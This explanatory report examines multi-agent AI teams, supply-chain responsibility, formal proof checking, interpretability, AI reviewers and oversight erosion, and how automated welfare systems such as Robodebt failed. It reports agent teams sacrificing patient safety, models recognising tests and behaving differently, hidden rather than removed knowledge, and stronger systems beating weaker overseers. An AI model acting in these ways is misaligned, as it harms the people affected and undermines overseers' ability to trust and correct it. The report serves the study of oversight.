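Organisations increasingly split work among several AI agents, and two studies from 2026 compared such teams with a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which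 goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. The models ranked differently on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An agency therefore could not use tests of one agent, or the same team's results on another task, to predict how a team would behave.

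Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. In the news task, the difference fell only from 12 points to 10, so the behaviours explain much less of the gap there. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

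The researchers had agents review each other's work, told every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, and required coders to report concerns to the manager, but none of these measures helped reliably. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for the system's safety and could change any file. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team, compared with 24 points higher for the single agent. Catching more cases isn't always better, though, since a program that treats everybody catches every case.

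*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people but share a limited resource. It uses 77 scenarios to compare a team that has one agent per person against a single coordinator that serves everybody. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as shares of the best achievable result, with team members able to message each other.

| What the agents shared | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
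|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts about urgent patients spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | Instructions to book a same-day visit before ending the call |
| A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

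The teams failed for different reasons in each task. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often failed even though they had the information they needed. When facts were spread over several calls and the agents failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. In group orders, one person had an explicit request, and somebody sent it to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases. But the message reached that agent's working text before checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

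When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and let only a lead agent check out, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 47% of the time, about the same as in a plain rerun (46%). Blocking checkout while messages were unread raised this to 73%. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes, and a good shared record may help a team more than a lot of conversation.

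These results apply only partly to version B of the housing system. Its five parts serve one agency, and an ordinary program can decide which part runs next, so no part can fail to participate. The fault that Srinivasan and colleagues describe could still arise among the staff who maintain the parts, if each person tests only their own part and nobody tests the whole system.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

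Different companies may maintain the parts. One may supply a language model, another run it on its servers, and a third build the benefits software, while the agency adds its own instructions. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each participant can usually see and control only its own components. Audits tend to examine either the model alone or the finished application from outside, and neither approach shows how an error arose in between.

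They give an invented example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Every component does roughly what its maker intended, but together they turn a moment of stress into a workplace case. The employee could complain to the employer, the classification service or the model's developer, and each could blame someone else's component.

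Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between such systems and a blended soup, in which a cook can taste that something is wrong but can't take the ingredient out. They expect AI agents to make tracing harder, because an agent may choose its tools while it works, so the chain of components can differ between cases. An auditor then needs a record of which components handled each claim, as well as what each conclusion relied on.

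Parts that look separate may also depend on the same model. If all of the agency's 40 systems send their documents to one supplier's model, a fault in how it reads dates can affect every kind of decision at once. Any update to the model may also affect all 40 systems, so the agency loses much of the reduction in retesting that separate systems offered.

Copies of one model can cause trouble even when none of them makes a mistake. In an experiment described in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Together the services could complete eight jobs, but only if the agents didn't all choose the same one. The agents had identical prompts, and in some runs all nine chose the same service and left the other idle. If each had picked the more popular service with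 a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. A human team might make more varied choices because its members think differently.

### Contracts, whole-system audits and an owner

Engineers can prevent many faults at the joins by writing a contract for each part, which states what the part assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. Version B's contracts might include these terms:

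| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A payslip from an approved payroll provider | Gross pay in euros and the pay period, or "unclear" |
| Identity matching | A name and date of birth from an official document | One matching person, or "no certain match" |
| Income calculation | Gross pay and a known pay period | Gross monthly income under this year's formula |
| Eligibility rules | Income and household size for the same month | "Eligible", or the rule that the claim fails |
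| Payment | An eligible claim and a matched identity | One payment a month of at most 900 euros |

The engineers then compare each guarantee with the assumptions of the next part. This comparison would expose the confusion between gross and net pay before the agency decided any claims. While the system runs, ordinary software can check many of the terms and send a claim to a caseworker when a check fails. The checkout block for group orders worked in much the same way. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents only written rules against checking out early and overriding each other, without enforcing them, Claude teams improved but still performed well below the coordinator.

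Contracts are weaker where no program can test the guarantee. Software can confirm that a pay period is one of the permitted answers, but not that it matches the slip. Contracts also can't guarantee fairness by treating each part in isolation. The agency could require a ratio of 96% from each of five parts, but this protects the overall result only if each part is measured on the people who reach it.

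An audit of the whole system therefore has to accompany the contracts. The auditor follows a sample of claims from submission to payment or refusal, compares the outcomes with the correct decisions, and uses the intermediate results to find where each error arose. The auditor needs access to every part, which the agency would have to secure in its contracts with suppliers.

The agency also needs one named person responsible for the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues found that requiring coders to report problems to the manager did not work reliably, probably because a coder who never runs the complete system has little to report. The safety lead, who had to make sure the whole system was safe and could change any part of it, was more successful. These results suggest that a human owner would also need time to run tests on complete claims and the authority to stop any part, including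 one that a supplier maintains. The evidence comes from AI agents, all Claude models, so it is only suggestive about people.

### What splitting costs

Comparisons of modular and end-to-end systems differ by field. In recent studies of AI agents, splitting work among them often reduced accuracy. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study of 260 configurations in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks with sequential steps. In another study they cite, simulated firms of agents were more effective than individual agents, but less aligned with their developers' values. Their own clinic teams rose from 71% to 95% with better instructions, overtaking the coordinator, which scored 84% without those instructions. MAKER, the puzzle-solving system, also succeeded by splitting up its work, but it had a clear division of labour and a reliable check after each step, whereas the weaker teams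 had to decide for themselves who should do what.

Teams of agents may also fail to use the knowledge of their best members. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that agents tended to average the views of experts and non-experts instead of giving the experts more weight. Larger teams averaged more, and this was associated with worse performance. Averaging also made teams more robust against a member trying to mislead them, so an organisation might accept some loss of accuracy for that protection.

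Communication among agents can use a lot of tokens. Running the 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once with teams of Opus 5 agents that message each other takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. This is 63% of the tokens needed to run every arrangement in the study. A fixed sequence like version B should need far fewer, because each part receives only the data it needs, but it still requires contracts, logs and tests at every join.

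Checkpoints add delay. If a tenant's claim waits half a working day for a caseworker at each of five checkpoints, the tenant gets an answer two and a half working days later, even if each check takes under a minute. The agency can shorten the delay by having one caseworker check all five results together, but then a mistake in the first result will affect the other four before anyone sees it.

Whether splitting a system up is worthwhile depends partly on how many more errors reviewers catch as a result. Suppose version A gets 200 of 20,000 claims a year wrong, and caseworkers review every claim. If they have to apply the rules themselves to find its errors, they might catch only 31%, as in the greenhouse gas experiment, and miss 138. If they can find version B's errors by comparing a figure with its source, they might catch 77%. Version B could then make 600 errors, three times as many, and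 caseworkers would still miss only 138.

That estimate is too favourable to version B, because some of its errors, including those that arise where its parts connect, will be hard to see in any single result. If caseworkers catch half of its errors at the higher rate and half at the lower, they catch 54% overall, and version B can make only 300 errors before it does worse than version A. Splitting the system is more likely to help if the agency does so only where the parts exchange something simple that a caseworker can check. Reading a payslip is easy to separate from calculating income, because only a few labelled figures pass between them. A judgement about whether a tenant is in genuine hardship may depend on the whole file, and splitting it into five smaller judgements could lose important details without making any of them easier to check.

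## Can interpretability and automated checking replace these limits?

The housing agency could avoid the drawbacks of splitting its system up by keeping version A, the single large model, and having other software check it. This is the strongest alternative to limiting a system to a narrow scope and few steps, because software can check decisions about as fast as they are made. If it works, human attention no longer limits how large a system can be. The checker could be a program that checks proofs, a tool that reads the model's internal computations, or a second AI model that reviews the first one's decisions.

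### Checking a proof of any length

A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed symbolic language, using only stated axioms and permitted rules. Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* explains that a computer can check such a proof by comparing the form of each line with the rules, without considering what the symbols mean. One common rule permits the line "B" if earlier lines contain "A" and "if A then B". To check a use of this rule, the computer only has to find those two lines and confirm that they match. Checking the ten-millionth line works the same way as checking the tenth, so a longer proof takes more computing time but doesn't need a more sophisticated checker.

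A person who judges 99.9% of proof steps correctly will almost certainly misjudge at least one step in a 10,000-step proof, while a checker that applies its rules correctly will misjudge none, however long the proof is. People therefore only need to trust the checker, not whoever wrote the proof. Even a language model that is wrong half the time can propose steps, because the checker rejects the bad ones.

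The checker may also have faults, and a single fault could affect any proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof language Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. But only Lean's kernel has to be right, and it is small enough for experts to examine closely.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how far this method can go. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had rewritten the proof in Lean in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing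 the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the result has about 43.1 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need 68 working years to read it.

The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls a key theorem in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe proving it a different way.

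### What the checker leaves to people

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

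Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. At a minute per line, an expert could read them in about 13 working days, far less than 68 years. But Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

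OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts shows how easily readers could misunderstand the phrase "checked in Lean". Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

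An outsider also needs enough computing power to run the check. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An auditor in that position depends on the audited company for the computing power to check its claim.

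For most benefit or credit decisions, nobody can write the statement. The housing agency could attach a formal proof to every refusal, showing that the decision follows from the recorded facts and the written rules. In the wage-slip case, the proof would be valid but the refusal would still be wrong, because the proof would assume that the recorded pay period was correct. "Genuine hardship" has no formal definition, and a lender's judgement that someone will probably repay is a prediction that only later events can test.

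Konrad and colleagues likewise treat formal checks as decisive only inside a specified formal system. For decisions about credit, hiring and welfare, they look to institutional checks. They count software test suites as empirical evidence, because tests are always incomplete.

### Reading a model's neurons

Interpretability research could help where no formal statement exists, by showing what a model based its decision on. Much recent work concerns neurons, the small units inside a network. A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the information that later layers receive.

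In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers mostly did not need a second model to make sense of a network's neurons. For years many had trained such a model to separate concepts they thought were mixed together, and studied it instead. They considered individual neurons too confusing to study, because one neuron could respond to things as different as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the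 percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage of text. Against random text, it was right 95% of the time. But if a neuron fires in only one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, there will be about 50 false predictions of firing for every correct one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

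Anthropic published a compatible result in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can fire for inputs that have little in common and still make the same contribution. One neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that researchers can trace a model's computations through its neurons about as efficiently as through the separately trained features.

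Being able to understand each neuron does not make the whole model understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor would therefore have more to read in a larger model even if every neuron were perfectly clear. In Lipton's terms, such a model would be decomposable but far from simulatable.

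Partial understanding can still be useful in an audit. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comparing each neuron before and after further training helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. In the same article, most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the model questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

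Another tool translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

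Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates more on catching misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of incidents. This work would help an auditor but would not explain every decision.

At the housing agency, an auditor might look for neurons that respond to foreign surnames, switch them off and see whether fewer tenants get refused. This could uncover discrimination that nobody would find in the model's written reasoning. But the auditor would need the supplier to provide the model's weights.

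### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Information inside a model may not affect its answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of those hazards in its answers, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The probe scored 98.2% on AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the two groups. The researchers describe the difference between 98.2% and 45.1% as a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

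The 53-point gap is misleading because the two figures measure different things. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, whereas 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model's answers caught. A test can rank almost every case correctly and still miss many hazards if its alarm threshold is too high. The program that searched the answers for warnings also missed some warnings, and a refined version of the program raised the share caught to 72.9%.

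The choice of cases may also have helped the probe. A doctor wrote half of them, including 132 of the hazards, while the other half were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 83%.

The attempts to correct the model's mistakes are more informative. The table shows the best reported result for each kind of intervention and the correct warnings that the intervention eliminated.

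| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Amplifying 20 hazard-related features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing one layer of Qwen towards its typical state for hazards it had caught | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at the next layer, twice as hard | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

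Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B worked about as well as changing the relevant ones. Even the best method left 76% of Qwen's missed hazards uncorrected. The study covers one task and two fairly small models. The researchers also had to train their own feature-finding tool on only 400 cases, so better tools might do better. Retraining the model might also correct errors that these interventions did not.

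Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The housing agency could train one to read the pay period from version A's internal state and alert a caseworker whenever the reading conflicts with the income in the letter. This would give version A something like version B's pay-period field. But staff would have to label many payslips to train and test the probe, and a correct reading would not prove that the model had used the pay period. Version B avoids that doubt because its income calculation gets the pay period only from its pay-period field.

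### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer most directly addresses the shortage of human attention. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The national benefits office in the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and has ten people who can check 700. If an AI reviewer catches 80 of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, it flags 278 in total, so the staff can check all of those and another 422 at random. If they recognise every error they see, they correct about 81 a day, compared with seven from a random sample alone.

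The office cannot assume that the reviewer will keep catching 80%, especially if the system it checks is more capable. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured both sides' abilities in Elo points. They also modelled chains of oversight, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that such chains would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates fell as the gap grew.

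In those games, the stronger side was trying to win. Software that misreads a payslip is not trying to deceive, and a modest model may be able to check a pay period against the payslip. The figures are therefore weak evidence about routine errors. They are more relevant when a reviewer has to judge a long argument from a more capable model. Konrad and colleagues want organisations to measure how a reviewer's accuracy changes with the gap in capability, as part of the evidence for Verification Coverage.

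Two models can make the same errors even when they are equally capable. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the reviewer from another supplier may not help much.

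Suppose the benefits office measured its reviewer's 80% catch rate with planted errors, but half of the real errors come from faded payslips that both models misread. The reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so it finds 40 of the 100 errors made each day. A second AI reviewer that also misreads faded payslips would raise that only to 48.

The staff's random checks can reveal the problem. If the AI reviewer caught 80 errors a day as expected, people checking a random sample of the claims it had passed would find about 17 errors in 20 working days. With the blind spot, they would find about 57. The office therefore still needs people to check claims that the AI reviewer has passed, using the payslips themselves rather than either model's account of them.

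### How present oversight may erode

Automated checks that work today may work less well on future models. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined this risk through a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concluded that current oversight of advanced AI depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers act.

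UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says that existing methods largely work well for current systems. But these methods depend on models reasoning in readable text, having limited ability to game tests, and representing information internally in ways people can interpret. The report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade. Models already recognise tests more often and may behave differently in them. Future models might store memories as lists of numbers, which an auditor could not read as easily as a text log. Tools that read a model's internal state are not yet mature enough to compensate, although some companies have started using simple probes in their products.

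The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how far to rely on automated checks. One was whether models that reason entirely in hidden internal states will replace those that write out their reasoning. If they do, overseers will lose one of their best sources of evidence. Another was whether watching and blocking a model's actions is enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence that the model itself is safe before they release it.

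The experts also disagreed about whether a model's behaviour in staged situations that tempt it to misbehave resembles its behaviour in real use. Some of the value of a clean test result depends on this. They were similarly divided about whether a model trained to be honest and open will remain so outside training. An agency could not settle either question by running more of the same tests.

Interviews are weak evidence about the future, but AISI's later tests point in the same direction. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties they had tracked were weakening, some faster than expected. Taylor had described the state of oversight at the time of the May report as "Not great, not terrible", writing about that report in a personal capacity.

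The May report recommends using several kinds of check that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. It also advises developers not to train models on the most informative monitoring signals, so that at least one independent check remains. More immediately for an agency, evidence about an automated check can go out of date when the model changes. An AI reviewer that caught 80% of errors in March needs to be tested again if the supplier updates the reviewer or the model it reviews in June.

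### Where automated checks can relax the limits

How far the agency can rely on automated checks depends on whether anyone can establish the right answer, and on how soon.

| Task | Useful automated check | What the agency can relax | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating income and applying written rules | Formal proof or a complete test | The number of steps between human checks | Compare the formal rules with the law |
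| Reading common types of payslip | An AI reviewer, preferably with separate payroll data | The share of readings that people check | Check flagged claims and a random sample of the rest |
| Predicting fraud or repayment | Comparison with later outcomes | Human review of low-risk approvals, while recent audits support it | Decide refusals and investigate new patterns |
| Judging genuine hardship | None that settles the answer | Nothing, though software may help organise the file | Make the decision |

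In the first row, a proof can cover a million steps as easily as ten, so limiting the number of steps would achieve little. In the second and third rows, the agency should relax human checking only as far as measured error rates allow, and only for decisions it can reverse before they do serious harm. These include small awards but not repayment demands.

None of these checks removes the need to limit a system's data and actions. A proof that a refusal follows from the rules doesn't show that the software should have been able to read the tenant's medical records, and an accurate probe can't stop a letter that has already gone out. Automated checks also tend to work better on narrow tasks, because an AI reviewer that has to redecide a whole case may share many of the weaknesses of the model it checks.

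## Would such limits have prevented known failures, and does the law require them?

Between 2013 and 2023, public bodies in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands used four automated decision systems that flagged people for debts, fraud or closer investigation. Many of them had done nothing wrong. Inquiries, courts and journalists have since established much of what happened, so we can ask whether narrow scope and frequent checks would have prevented the harm.

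### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits in past years. A short calculation divided a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figure implied an overpayment and the person did not explain the difference, the department demanded the money back.

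Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia points out that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights of the year and claims benefit for the other 16, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office's total for her is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$16,000 of income while on benefit.

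Judge Beach (2026) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The scheme continued even though a benefits appeal tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. In November 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million on top of refunds. A public inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

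Human checks had previously limited the number of debts. The department used to find about 300,000 mismatches a year between tax and benefit records, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, asking employers if necessary. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, describes how the department stopped asking employers, left recipients to find the evidence themselves, and planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as before.

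Full automation began only in September 2016. For a year from July 2015, staff applied the same method by hand and processed 100,000 cases, five times the earlier number. The method was still unlawful, even though a person handled each case.

Glenn's investigation also shows how an audit can miss the main fault. Glenn examined the business rules behind the software and concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The more important question was whether those rules complied with the Social Security Act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry, found in 2023 that they did not, and that averaging as the department used it did not produce accurate results. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a web page by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, reproduces passages from the inquiry's report that describe how officials concealed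 critical information from the ombudsman. The passages also mention a pilot whose results implied that 60% of the planned cases would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went ahead.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and whether claimants had committed fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state rechecked some of these cases and found that 93% of those were wrong. According to the magazine Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people during the 22 months when it ran without human backup. Some of them faced criminal charges.

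About 28,000 more fraud findings from those years involved people to some extent. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of those it had rechecked that year. At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 would be wrong. The staff may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways. Either way, a check that leaves nearly half of fraud findings wrong is too weak to justify accusing anyone. Bridge Michigan gives a higher total, 40,000 people with valid claims, and reports that the state designed the system to run without human oversight.

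Appeals exposed part of the problem, as administrative law judges referred to faulty data in many of their decisions. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an audit by Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS also averaged earnings, over a quarter of a year, and automatically found fraud when somebody did not answer a questionnaire in time. If they were right, Michigan made much the same mistake as Australia and also accused people of dishonesty on the basis of it.

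### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Repayment demands put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The 35,000 includes parents whom officials pursued for reasons other than the model, so it does not measure the model's error rate.

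In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as an indicator in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reporting on the wider scandal criticised an all-or-nothing approach under which parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The committee blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the officials.

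Staff checked the claims that the model selected, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that nobody told them why a claim had received a high score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model. A limit that banned the model from using nationality, or anything that closely tracks it, would have addressed the model's discrimination but not the repayment rule, which could turn a minor mistake in a family's paperwork into a large debt.

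### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation, using 15 facts such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes the output as advice only. One employee would check whether an application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

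The first version was nonetheless biased, although the type of bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis by a group of investigative journalists, gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
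| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. This is possible because investigators considered a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The figures imply shares of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88 gives the 40% not worth investigating) and 47% for Dutch ones. The investigators' judgements were subjective and could have been biased.

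The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight than others in training, which removed most of the difference between nationalities. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, as well as women. It also flagged more applications than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that needed attention. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

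Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging an application was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Outsiders could establish all this because the city disclosed the model's code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. They had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. They still got more access than most auditors of public systems.

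A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected from the start that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart said Amsterdam had used every recommended safeguard on a fundamentally bad idea. But the unfairness continued after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, according to its own analysis.

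### What caused the harm

Opacity and size explain less of the harm in these cases than one might expect.

| System | Size or opacity | Scope | Human review | The rule or model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Minor cause: the calculation was simple | One narrow question, but with power to demand money | Staff stopped establishing the facts | Averaging was unlawful and unreliable |
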